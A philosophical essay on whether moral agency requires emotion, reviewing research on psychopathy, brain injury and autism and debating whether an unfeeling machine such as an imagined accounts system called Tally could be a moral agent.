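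A different objection is that Acme's members supply the feeling, so Acme isn't an example of responsibility without it. Semler notes that companies have conscious members, so someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can say that the members' consciousness still plays a necessary part. Madva finds it plausible that a group made up entirely of zombies couldn't be responsible in the way that ordinary groups can.

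Björnsson and Hess can answer that the members' feelings aren't Acme's. LeBar (2019) points out that, on their view, the company itself must have the relevant properties, not just the people in it. But Acme may depend on feelings that aren't its own, as a blind judge may depend on a clerk who can see. Björnsson and Hess suggest that it could hire people with "an especially good practical understanding of responsibility and guilt". Those people presumably got their understanding from having felt guilty about other things. If so, it doesn't matter much that none of them feels guilty about this river.

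One could test the objection by replacing everyone at Acme with people like the bookkeeper. If the company still noticed the harm it did, made amends for its own reasons and changed its ways, it never needed its members' feelings. If it slowly stopped noticing the harm, those feelings were essential. No company has a staff like that, so the example of Acme can't settle the matter, and anyone who is sure of the result has probably already decided what the bookkeeper can do on his own.

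## Evidence from people with reduced or altered emotion

Nobody has ever met a wholly unemotional person. The nearest real cases are people whose emotions are unusually shallow, changed after a brain injury, or hard for them to identify. Both sides of the debate cite studies of these people.

A man with psychopathy may never feel guilty but still lose his temper when somebody cheats him at cards. His lack of guilt may explain any poor moral judgements he makes. But if he makes good ones, that doesn't show that emotion is unnecessary, because the emotions he still has may be enough. So this kind of evidence works best against claims about a particular emotion, such as the claim that every moral agent must feel guilt.

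Many of these people also had ordinary emotions when they were learning right from wrong. A woman who injures her brain at forty learned as a child not to bite her brother, probably from his screams and her mother's anger, and she may still be relying on that lesson. Emotional deficits also rarely occur alone. People with psychopathy tend to be impulsive, and injuries to the front of the brain often impair planning. When someone with either condition steals a car, it may be because he felt nothing for the owner or because he didn't think about the consequences.

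### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, shallow emotion and a lack of guilt with manipulativeness and poor self-control. Clinicians usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which they score from interviews and records. Russell's Jack, who knows the moral rules but feels nothing when anyone breaks them, is roughly a psychopath without the impulsiveness.

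The best-known test of what psychopaths understand was originally for children. As Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three distinguish conventional rules from moral ones. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair put similar questions to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths mostly didn't draw the distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

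The psychopaths treated talking in class as seriously as pulling hair, and said it would be wrong even with permission. This is a strange mistake for people who don't care about victims, who might be expected to treat pulling hair as lightly as talking in class. Blair suggested that the men wanted to show the staff that they had learned the rules. That may be right, but a man who knew how ordinary people think about classroom rules could have made a better impression by saying that talking is fine with permission.

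Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task to make this sort of strategy harder. They told 109 prisoners with varying levels of psychopathy that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, and asked them to sort the acts, so a prisoner could no longer do well by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, although some components of the score did, as did some factors unrelated to psychopathy. Levy criticises the forced choice. One difficulty is that someone who knows how many of the acts are wrong can pick out the ones people seem to mind most, without understanding why they mind. The result still counts against relying on Blair's twenty men to show that psychopaths can't tell the two kinds of rule apart.

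Other researchers have used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In the usual pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one dilemma, someone can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person, and in the other, by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing the man. If horror at pushing him explains the difference, psychopaths should object to it less than other people do.

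Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. During a stressful test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which suggests that the psychopaths' emotional responses were flatter. Yet all three groups were more willing to cause impersonal harms, like flipping the switch, than personal ones, like pushing the man. There was no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.81), and none on a questionnaire about matters such as how important it is to keep promises and not to steal.

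The Dutch results don't fully support the title's claim that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. With only fourteen psychopaths, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, and on eight of the eleven dilemmas about harming someone for other people's benefit, the psychopaths were on average the most willing to do it. The dilemmas also ended with the question "Would you do it?", which asks what a person would do rather than what is right, and the answers to those questions can differ. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that students with more psychopathic traits differed from other students in what they would choose but not in what they judged acceptable. That finding fits the claim about knowing but not caring better than the Dutch results do.

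Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). This accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between people, and a researcher would need roughly 400 participants to have a good chance of detecting it. The correlation was 0.16 for sacrificial dilemmas. For tests that ask people to explain or rank the reasons for a moral decision, it was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, so even the small overall figure may be too high.

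The results also depend on which answers are counted as atypical. Marshall and colleagues scored willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a deficit, because researchers expected psychopaths to give that answer. But a utilitarian such as Bentham would have given it too. Someone who says he would push a stranger off a bridge to save five people may be thinking of the five, or he may not mind harming the stranger.

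In newer experiments, researchers try to separate these explanations by varying whether acting in a dilemma does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, people with more psychopathic traits are less sensitive to moral norms. The review also describes an experiment in which some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. The answers suggested that people high in psychopathy understand society's standards somewhat differently and also hold different standards of their own.

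Researchers still disagree about how strongly the evidence links psychopathy to impaired moral judgement. A 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues found no consistent, well-replicated evidence of a deficit. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, used the newer method. An extract on the blog Ethical Psychology criticises Larsen's review for covering only dilemma studies of the older kind, and reports substantial deviations among people with elevated psychopathic traits, mainly in how far they conform to norms. Total psychopathy scores may also hide effects that cancel out, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that four components of psychopathy related to moral decisions in opposing ways.

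On this evidence, psychopathic people's moral judgements differ from other people's, but much less than their reputation suggests. If people relied on felt guilt and empathy to tell right from wrong, those who have least of them should do very badly on these tests. Instead, they do slightly worse than others, or in some studies no worse. They may be repeating what they have heard others say, as Little's worry about borrowed moral concepts implies, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether they are.

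### Are psychopaths to blame?

Philosophers who discuss psychopaths usually simplify them. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, considers a psychopath who reasons well in general but cannot see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. The experiments don't show how many real psychopaths are like this, because someone could classify hair-pulling correctly every time and still not treat the child's pain as a reason to let go.

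Suppose a psychopathic landlord turns off a tenant's heating in January so that she will move out. Gary Watson would say that the landlord is cruel, and that the cruelty is his own, because he has reflected on what he wants and chosen to act against her. In Shoemaker's terms, the action is attributable to him. But Watson denies that the landlord is accountable for it. Holding him accountable means addressing a moral demand to him, and Watson thinks psychopaths lack the capacity for "moral reciprocity or mutual recognition" that would make the demand intelligible.

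Talbert thinks the tenant can fairly resent the landlord, who knew she would be cold, weighed his options, and decided that this was no reason to leave the heating on. A second landlord does the same thing for the same money and never asks whether it is justified. Unlike the first, he could have seen that it wasn't if he had thought about it, but neither man did see it. Talbert doubts that this unused ability makes the second landlord the only one who deserves resentment.

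Dana Nelkin, whom Talbert is answering, thinks that psychopaths aren't even cruel. She argues that failing to respect someone is different from disrespecting her, and illustrates this with Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature that can judge only whether things taste good and how to get them. If Psychlops eats you, it has acted as though your death didn't matter, but it is too simple to be malicious. Nelkin thinks the psychopath, however much cleverer he is, is no more able than Psychlops to see anyone's interests as reasons. On her view, only someone who is aware of a moral consideration and still doesn't care about it can show real disrespect.

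Talbert's best reply is that this condition excuses too many people. The second landlord never thought of the moral consideration either. If disrespect requires actual awareness, most thoughtless people escape blame along with the psychopath. If it requires only the capacity for awareness, Nelkin has to explain why having an unused capacity makes his thoughtlessness contemptuous. She could say that it is fair to expect him to use it, which is a good reason to treat the two men differently. But that reason concerns what we can fairly demand of people, which brings her closer to Watson.

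Talbert and Watson may disagree less than they seem to. Talbert allows that resentment may, strictly speaking, be fitting only towards someone capable of moral understanding. Even then, he says, the tenant can feel something very like resentment, which responds to the fact that a rational person has deliberately set himself against her without justification. Watson could agree, but he would add that it's no use her explaining to the landlord why he ought to care, and nothing in Talbert's argument shows otherwise.

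Neither man's argument counts against the bookkeeper, who can see Ines's interests as reasons. Nelkin imagines a psychopath who makes people happy because he happens to enjoy seeing them have a good time. She says he isn't kind, because he does nothing for anyone else's sake. The bookkeeper gets no enjoyment from telling Ines about the tax change, but he tells her for her sake, so by Nelkin's standard he is capable of kindness, unlike the psychopath.

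An argument from psychopaths against the bookkeeper has to show that psychopaths fail to see other people's pain as a reason because they don't feel enough, and that nobody who feels nothing could see it as one. The first claim is plausible, at least as part of the explanation, but no study of psychopaths could establish the second.

### Brain injury in adults and in children

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies behind the lower middle of the forehead. People who suffer damage to it as adults often keep their intelligence, memory and knowledge of social rules but lose much of their capacity for guilt, shame and compassion. This makes them better than psychopaths for testing what emotion contributes, because researchers can compare them with people who have injuries elsewhere in the brain.

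Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six of these patients, twelve people with other brain injuries and twelve healthy people. A neuropsychologist who didn't know what the study was testing judged that five of the six patients had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt in everyday life. None of the six had a normal skin-conductance response (a slight increase in sweating) to pictures of disasters and mutilated bodies.

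Everyone answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. The patients answered much like everybody else on the 18 that raised no moral issue and on the 11 moral ones in which the harm was impersonal. They differed only on some of the 21 that involved harming someone directly. In eight of those, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it, nearly all the comparison participants rejected the proposed action, and so did all six patients. In the 13 harder cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants and 5.4 times those of the people with other injuries.

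Koenigs and colleagues claim only that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in a select group of dilemmas. Normal judgement need not be correct, since a utilitarian would say that the patients got the hard cases right. The researchers suggest that without the usual aversion, the patients relied on rules they knew, such as that one shouldn't hurt people and that saving more lives is better. In the easy cases, those rules led to the ordinary answer. The bookkeeper would have to proceed in roughly the same way. The patients' answers don't suggest that they had stopped making moral judgements.

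It is also uncertain which emotion matters. Cima and colleagues ask why feeling less embarrassment or guilt should make people more willing to harm someone in these dilemmas but not in others. Results from another group of patients give some support to the idea that arousal plays a part. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. These patients refused more often than healthy people to sacrifice one person for several, and their skin responses during the task were stronger than usual. Across the two injuries, then, less arousal goes with more willingness to do the harm, although the injuries must differ in many other ways.

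The age at injury makes a large difference. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were sixteen months old. Both had grown up in stable homes. As adults they lied, stole and showed little remorse, as some people injured later in life also do. But unlike those people, they reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared a larger number of patients and found that those injured as children were unusually willing to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for their own benefit, while those injured as adults rejected such actions, as healthy people do.

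This is the best human evidence for the global claim. It fits Russell's suggestion that a child who lacks moral emotions can't learn morality in the usual way. People injured as adults seem to rely partly on what they learned before the injury, while people injured in infancy have no earlier learning to rely on. Anyone who thinks an agent could do without emotion from the start must explain how it would come to care about other people at all.

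The early prefrontal injuries of Anderson's two patients impaired more than their moral feeling. Both patients were also bad at learning from rewards and penalties in a gambling task that had nothing to do with morality. A child who can't learn from consequences will find it hard to learn table manners, let alone fairness. These cases show that human children need a working prefrontal cortex to develop moral concern, and probably that they need the emotional responses it supports. They can't show whether moral concern might develop in some other way in a creature that isn't a human child.

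These responses may not have to be conscious. A skin-conductance response is a change in the sweat glands, and a person may not notice it. If losing such responses causes the patients' impairments, the evidence is about functional emotion, which needn't be felt. An agent with functional emotion but no feelings, like the first version of Ana, would still have what these patients lack.

### Judging without being moved

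In a 2003 paper, Adina Roskies cites patients injured in adulthood as evidence against internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement always motivates. She argues that these patients make genuine moral judgements, because they use moral words as they did before the injury and can reason about moral problems to ordinary conclusions. But she thinks these conclusions often don't motivate them, because they behave badly in daily life and lack the skin responses that normally accompany motivation in other people. If she is right on both points, internalism is false.

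An internalist can question either point. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that the evidence that these patients judge well comes mostly from their answers to hypothetical questions about what somebody should do. A patient who can say what Heinz ought to do about his wife's medicine may still fail to think, when it matters, "I ought to do this now". Internalists have this second kind of judgement in mind, and no laboratory study has shown that the patients make it and then ignore it.

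The evidence that motivation is missing is weaker still. A flat skin response doesn't show that someone isn't motivated, since most people are motivated to pay their bills and do so without sweating. Bad behaviour doesn't show it either, since the patients may be weakly motivated and then get distracted or tempted. Roskies hasn't refuted internalism, but she has made it harder to defend, because its defenders have to assume a motive that nobody can detect.

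Her conclusion would both help and weaken the case for an unemotional moral agent. If she is right, a person can keep moral judgement after losing most moral emotion, which supports the bookkeeper's claim to be a moral agent. But the same patients would also show that judgement without emotion can fail to move a person to act, and a being that judged perfectly but never acted on its judgements would hardly be acting for moral reasons. The bookkeeper needs something besides judgement to move him. His concern is supposed to do that, but the patients' families would probably say that the patients had lost their concern.

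### What philosophers got wrong about autism

In 2002, Kennett argued that autistic people show how someone can be a moral agent without empathy. Many psychologists then thought that autistic people and psychopaths both lacked it. Yet autistic people often care a great deal about doing right, and are more likely to be upset by unfairness than to profit from it. So a lack of empathy can't be what is wrong with psychopaths. Kennett concluded that the two groups differ in how they treat reasons. On her account, which draws heavily on Kant, an autistic person may struggle to guess what others feel, but she still wants to know what she has reason to do and acts on it once she knows. A psychopath doesn't take reasons seriously enough, even when they concern his own long-term interests.

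McGeer agreed in a 2008 reply that autistic people are moral agents, but disagreed that reason explains why. She thinks human moral concern has several sources, including affection for other people, a sense of one's place in a social group, and a desire for the world to have some order and meaning. She suggested that the desire for order and meaning is often especially strong in autistic people. Someone who can't bear broken rules has strong feelings about them, so what Kennett took for respect for reason would be a passion for order, and autistic people would not be an example of moral agency without emotion.

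Kennett can fairly answer that wanting order isn't the same as wanting to do right. Imagine a man who relies on the office seating plan and hates any change to it. When he learns that it seats a colleague with bad hearing too far from the speaker at meetings, he asks the manager to change it, knowing that he will be miserable for a week. If he had acted from a passion for order, he would have left the plan alone. He seems to be moved by the colleague's need. But McGeer can accept this and say that caring about the colleague is another feeling, which the example doesn't rule out.

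Both philosophers relied on a view of autism that later evidence has not supported. Affective empathy, sharing another person's feeling, is different from cognitive empathy, correctly identifying it. When Isabel Dziobek and colleagues tested the two separately in 2008, adults with Asperger syndrome had more trouble than others working out what people in photographs were feeling, but reported just as much emotional response to them. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues found nearly opposite difficulties in two groups of boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others thought but cared less about their distress, while the autistic boys had trouble working out what others thought.

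Alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, further complicates the evidence. It is separate from autism, but a 2019 meta-analysis by Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia estimated that about half of autistic people have it, against about one in twenty people in the comparison groups. Researchers who compare autistic with non-autistic people without measuring alexithymia may therefore attribute its effects to autism.

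Geoffrey Bird and colleagues separated the effects of autism and alexithymia in a 2010 study. They scanned people's brains while someone close to them received painful stimulation to the hand. The left anterior insula, which is active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain, responded less in people with more alexithymia. After accounting for alexithymia, the researchers found no difference between autistic and non-autistic participants. The study was small, but it fits a good deal of later work. Autistic people vary in empathy, as everyone does, and it is false that they lack it as a group.

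So Kennett's example fails, because autistic people don't lack empathy. But a study by Rebecca Brewer and colleagues (2015) suggests that she may have been partly right about how some of them make moral judgements. The researchers asked autistic and non-autistic people, matched for alexithymia, how acceptable it would be to make various remarks likely to arouse emotion in the listener. Among the non-autistic people, those with more alexithymia judged differently from the rest, as one would expect if people consult their feelings. Alexithymia made no such difference among the autistic people, who didn't seem to base their judgements on emotional information. Yet being autistic didn't in itself predict how acceptable a person found the remarks.

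If that result holds up, two people can reach similar moral verdicts, one through her feelings and the other mostly by some other means. But this is only one study, and its participants had plenty of emotion to draw on when learning which remarks hurt. It is still closer to the evidence needed for the bookkeeper's case than anything in the research on psychopaths.

Alexithymia by itself seems to have modest effects. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links it to greater willingness to sacrifice one person for several, through weaker concern for the victim. Dolan (2025), in *How psychopathy connects alexithymia to decisions that sacrifice others*, reports that the link is stronger in people who also have psychopathic traits. People with alexithymia have emotions, even if they can't tell whether they are angry or hungry. Nobody proposes excusing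 them from keeping their promises, so being able to recognise one's own feelings can't be a condition of moral agency.

### Perception, motivation and recognition

These studies are most informative about emotion's possible role in moral perception, though their findings there are patchy. Someone who rarely feels a given emotion may be bad at noticing when he causes it. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that people with more psychopathic traits differed from others in judging whether it is acceptable to frighten someone, but barely differed in judging physical harm. A man who is never afraid can easily recognise that a broken arm is bad for its owner, but a threat can seem harmless to him. This is good evidence for Goldie's point about Irene and the ice, that feeling an emotion adds something to one's understanding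 of its object. The bookkeeper was likely to have this sort of limited gap in moral perception, and he could narrow it by asking people what frightens them.

The evidence on motivation is more serious. Psychopaths, and many people with prefrontal injuries, behave much worse than you would expect from their answers to moral questions. Weak moral emotion is plausibly part of the reason, but it's hard to say how large a part, because the same people are impulsive, plan badly, or both. No study has found a group of people who lack moral emotion but have good self-control and a settled concern for others. If such people exist, researchers may have missed them by finding most of their participants in clinics and prisons.

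There is hardly any direct evidence on recognition, which Rietti's argument depends on. No experiment described here tested whether people with reduced emotion regard others as moral agents, and it isn't obvious how one could. *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (Dolan, 2025) describes research that comes fairly close. People with more psychopathic traits could tell when somebody had behaved unfairly but were less willing to punish that person, particularly if doing so would cost them money. They seem to have held back to save money, not because they failed to see that the other person was to blame.

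Patients with prefrontal damage raise a difficulty for Strawson. In a separate experiment that Koenigs and colleagues discuss, such patients played a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which the researchers attributed to poorly controlled anger. So people with little guilt or compassion can still be quick to take offence on their own behalf. Strawson said that the reactive attitudes stand or lapse together as human capacities, but these patients seem to have some without the others, like his moral idiot. One could reply that the patients were only frustrated. An experimenter could use Behdadi's test for blame to check this, by letting them discover that an insulting offer had been an honest mistake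 and seeing whether they calmed down.

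## Arguments about machines that feel nothing

The people in these studies all had some feelings, and so did the people who taught them right from wrong, but a machine might have none. Suppose Ines's bookkeeper retires and Ines buys a system called Tally, which keeps her accounts, writes to her suppliers and answers her questions, but feels nothing.

One version of Tally has functional emotions. When it finds that a flour supplier has been overcharging Ines, it keeps returning to his invoices in the middle of other work, discounts his assurances, and presses him to apologise to her. After telling Ines's brother too much about her debts, it searches its other messages for the same mistake and becomes more cautious with relatives. A plainer version has only a standing concern for the people it deals with, and works out each time what that concern requires. This version is much like the bookkeeper,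 except that he was conscious. He could taste Ines's bread, and perhaps he could get toothache. So an argument against Tally's moral agency may depend on its lack of consciousness, of pleasure and pain, or of emotion, and only an argument from lack of emotion would also count against the bookkeeper.

### Pain, value and moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing like Tally could be a moral agent. Her moral zombies give to charity and betray their friends just as humans do, but they have no experiences. She accepts that we can conceive of such creatures, but not that we can conceive of them as moral agents. Her argument is roughly this:

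1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, an agent must understand what it is to harm someone, and must value something, such as that person's wellbeing.
3. Nobody can understand what it is to inflict pain without some experience of pain.
4. Nobody can value anything without being able to feel.
5. Zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
6. So zombies and algorithms are not moral agents.

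Premises 3 and 4 are independent, and either would be enough to exclude Tally if the remaining premises are true. To support premise 3, Véliz imagines a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz thinks it is unclear whether it is responding to the woman's reason when it moves. But as Darwall's version showed, the woman can also tell the zombie to get off because it is her foot, and the zombie can understand that without knowing what pain is like. Many other wrongs don't depend on pain. Tally would have wronged Ines by disclosing her debts even if Ines had never found out. So a being that had never felt pain might understand one very large class of wrongs badly and still understand others.

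Véliz requires a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of every kind of pain, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She would presumably say that people born unable to feel physical pain get this general sense from grief, fear and other kinds of distress. By the same reasoning, someone who had no emotions but did get toothache would satisfy premise 3, which is about sentience. Véliz defines sentience as the capacity for pleasure and pain, which a being could have without emotions. She says that guilt, compassion and other moral emotions might also be necessary, but she argues only that sentience is. Her argument therefore rules out Tally as a moral agent, but not necessarily the bookkeeper.

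Premise 4 is more threatening, because a being that valued nothing would have no moral reasons. Véliz says that the "values" of an unfeeling machine would only be items on a list, perhaps with a number for the importance of each. A robot that offers to carry a woman's shopping is following an instruction. It has no desire to spare her arms and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Like Hume, Véliz thinks that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without the passions.

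However, Semler, who thinks a machine could be a moral agent without consciousness, relies on a theory of desire much like Whiting's, on which desires don't have to be felt. If that theory is right, Tally can desire that Ines be treated fairly, and so meet Hume's demand for something besides belief. To exclude Tally, Véliz has to show that passions move people only because people feel them. She mostly describes humans, who flinch at the thought of injuring someone and smile at the thought of making a friend happy. Her description is accurate, but it leaves open whether something unfelt could have the same effect on a different kind of agent.

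The version of Tally with functional emotions also fits the description of values as items on a list less well than the plain version does. Discovering the overcharging changes what it attends to, whom it believes and what it does next, without anyone adjusting a number. Véliz would still say that it values nothing, since her moral zombies have every functional emotion that humans have. On her view, a machine could acquire everything emotions do for people except the feeling and be no closer to valuing anything. That position is coherent, but this consequence makes premise 4 seem less obvious.

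Some of what Véliz says about algorithms has little to do with feeling. She describes software that finds customers for expensive American colleges whose diplomas are worth nothing to employers. It targets people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software can't consider whether it is right to prey on these people, and it can't resign. Nobody can persuade it to stop, because it responds only to reprogramming. (This is no longer true of all software. Chatbots now often change an answer when a user raises a good objection, though they may not treat the objection as a reason.) The recruiting software isn't a moral agent because it can't assess its own goal. Véliz recognises that a zombie could at least appear to do that, so she needs premises 3 and 4 to exclude it.

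She also argues that programs can only pursue proxies for morality. If a programmer tells a robot not to make people cry, the robot won't let a nurse vaccinate a child. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but there will always be another case nobody foresaw. Replying to a similar argument, Semler says that the problem is with rulebooks and has nothing to do with consciousness. Agents with feelings could follow a rulebook too, and an unfeeling agent could instead deliberate about each case as people do.

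Véliz says her most important worry is practical. If people treat machines as moral agents, the companies that build and sell them may escape blame for the harm the machines do. This could well happen, and it is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public. But a manager who tells her staff to cheat customers is still to blame, even though her staff are moral agents too. If Tally were a moral agent, Ines could hold both Tally and the software company responsible.

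### Robots that only seem to feel

Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that general intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Moral Appearances* (2010) that if morality depends on emotions and robots have none, engineers can at best build robots that follow moral rules. He called such robots "psychopathic" and thought they would be dangerous.

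The comparison with psychopaths is loose. A psychopath is dangerous partly because of the emotions he still has, such as anger and a taste for excitement, and partly because he doesn't care whom he hurts. A robot that only followed rules would lack those emotions, but it could still be dangerous when its rules conflicted or didn't cover a case, because it would have no concern for others to guide it. Even the plain version of Tally has this concern, so it would be a mistake to call it psychopathic.

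Coeckelbergh went on to suggest that robots might not need real emotions to take part in moral life. People can't observe each other's feelings directly, so they rely on faces, voices and behaviour. Perhaps, then, a robot that learned to give a convincing appearance of emotion could take part on similar terms. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) objects that we rely on appearances with other people because we already know that humans are conscious. If we know that a machine isn't conscious, its sad face can't be evidence that it is sad.

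Coeckelbergh might answer that the appearance matters in itself and doesn't have to be evidence of anything. But an appearance can be worth very little, as the con artist shows by smiling warmly at victims he has no regard for. Functional emotion, by contrast, affects what an agent attends to and does even when nobody is watching. Tally might display only columns of figures and still check every message for the mistake it made with Ines's brother, while another machine might apologise to her in a trembling voice and make the same mistake the next day. Ines would be much better off with Tally, which also has the better claim to be a moral agent.

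### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Semler imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except consciousness, and she asks what else it would have to lack as a result. Moral agents need to be able to act, to have moral concepts, and to understand and respond to moral reasons. She argues that the team could give the robot all of these capacities.

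To act, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country takes her passport when she goes to Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard doesn't have to feel a longing for it. Semler says the same about the teacher's deeper desire to share her knowledge, but that claim is less certain if, as some philosophers think, wanting something involves being disposed to enjoy getting it.

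The moral concept that seems most likely to require consciousness is pain. Semler distinguishes the concept a person applies to her own pain, on the basis of how it feels, from the one she applies to other people's. The robot could have the second. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that it is bad to cause it. It would lack part of the concept, but Semler points out that nobody has the whole of any concept, and she thinks this much would be enough for the robot to know its obligations. (She rejects Rodogno's comparison between "wrong" and "red" partly because it sets a higher standard than this.)

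Responding to moral reasons involves several abilities, and an agent may have some without the others. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that won't injure anyone. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short way, and let that reason affect which way he goes. He must also be able to decide differently if the reasons change. For example, someone dividing money between two people should reconsider if she learns that one of them has stolen from the other. Véliz thinks an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason". Semler replies that people often do what they think is right without feeling any pull, or while feeling pulled the other way. If we learned that a woman's feelings had played no part in a long series of sensible moral decisions, we wouldn't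 conclude that she had failed to respond to reasons.

Semler treats understanding more carefully, because a robot could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding any of it. She borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills that doesn't mention feeling. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Tally would have to explain that it shouldn't have told Ines's brother about her debts because the information was Ines's to share, and work out for itself that the same is true of her medical bills but not of her opening hours.

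Véliz can reply that an agent doesn't really understand any of this unless it has felt at least some pain or pleasure. Semler argues against this with examples of people who understand experiences they haven't had. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally, and people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like. Conversely, a woman who has been sad shouldn't assume that she therefore understands depression.

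These examples are weaker than the rest of Semler's case. The person who has never been a refugee has still been frightened and lost things, and people who worry about octopuses know what suffering is like, though not what it is like for an octopus. Having felt ordinary sadness may not be enough to understand depression, but it could still be necessary. She acknowledges that everyone in her examples is conscious, and that her claim about a being that has never had any experience is partly speculative.

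She would do better to ask what a small amount of experience would contribute. Véliz would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having once had a toothache helps someone understand morality in general. The second is especially hard to explain, because it isn't clear how a toothache would help Tally see that the loan officer insulted Ines by addressing her brother, or that Marek betrayed the bookkeeper by taking his clients. If Véliz answers that these wrongs hurt in other ways, Tally can ask the people they hurt, as the bookkeeper could. Tally's knowledge would then depend on beings who feel, but so does much of what anyone knows about other people's lives.

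### Motivation and theories that start from emotion

Semler considers the objection that an agent without consciousness might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. She answers that if only feelings could motivate moral action, people would help others just to feel good or to avoid feeling bad. Most philosophers reject that view, a form of psychological egoism, because people sometimes act for the sake of others or because it is right.

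Véliz can hold that moral motivation depends on feeling without accepting egoism, because a feeling can move someone without being his goal. A man who helps an injured stranger out of pity may aim only at the stranger's recovery and never think about how he himself will feel.

Semler's argument about desire is more convincing. If desires needn't be felt, an unfeeling agent can want other people to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than humans do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. She accepts that something would have to replace the motivation humans get from feelings. Functional emotions are an obvious candidate, since they would make Tally return to the invoices and press for the apology. The plain version has only its concern, and would have to be built so that its judgements about what matters regularly led it to act. The patients with prefrontal injuries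 often behave badly even though they judge well, which suggests that this link between judgement and action can't be taken for granted.

Her conclusion is about consciousness in general, not only felt emotion, yet it doesn't fully answer the global claim. A being without consciousness can't feel emotion, so if such a being could be a moral agent, felt emotion isn't necessary for moral agency. But since zombies have functional emotions, someone could agree with her about them and still think that an agent without functional emotion would never notice or care enough to be a moral agent. She describes her four capacities without mentioning emotion of either kind, but that doesn't show that they can exist without functional emotion.

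Semler also concedes that her argument won't persuade everyone. She argues that an unconscious agent could be responsible if responsibility depends on recognising, understanding and responding to moral reasons. Emotions are more central to some theories, including Strawson's and Shoemaker's, and she allows that supporters of these theories might even take her argument as a reason to prefer them. Someone who already thinks that a robot with all four capacities couldn't be responsible may conclude that responsibility requires emotion too. Semler's argument therefore makes it harder to exclude unfeeling agents on the ground that they couldn't understand morality, but it doesn't refute these theories. Her opponents still have to explain what else such agents lack.

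She argues in the thesis that existing systems are not moral agents, because they lack the mental states needed for intentional action, and their responsiveness to moral reasons and their moral understanding fall far short of what moral agency requires. Better engineering might correct these faults, whereas on Véliz's view no improvement would be enough unless it produced sentience.

### Decisions for those who feel

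Even if Tally were a moral agent, people might have good reasons not to let it make certain decisions. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler supposes that engineers have built moral agents without consciousness, and argues that we should sometimes care whether a moral agent is one of these or a human. She finds two asymmetries, one in moral status and one in emotion. First, she assumes that only conscious beings are moral patients, so the machine could wrong us but we couldn't wrong it. (Véliz takes every moral agent to be a moral patient too, and would not accept that there could be such an agent.) Second, the machine could know that breaking a promise would upset someone and count this as a reason to keep it, but it couldn't feel guilty about breaking it or share that person's disappointment.

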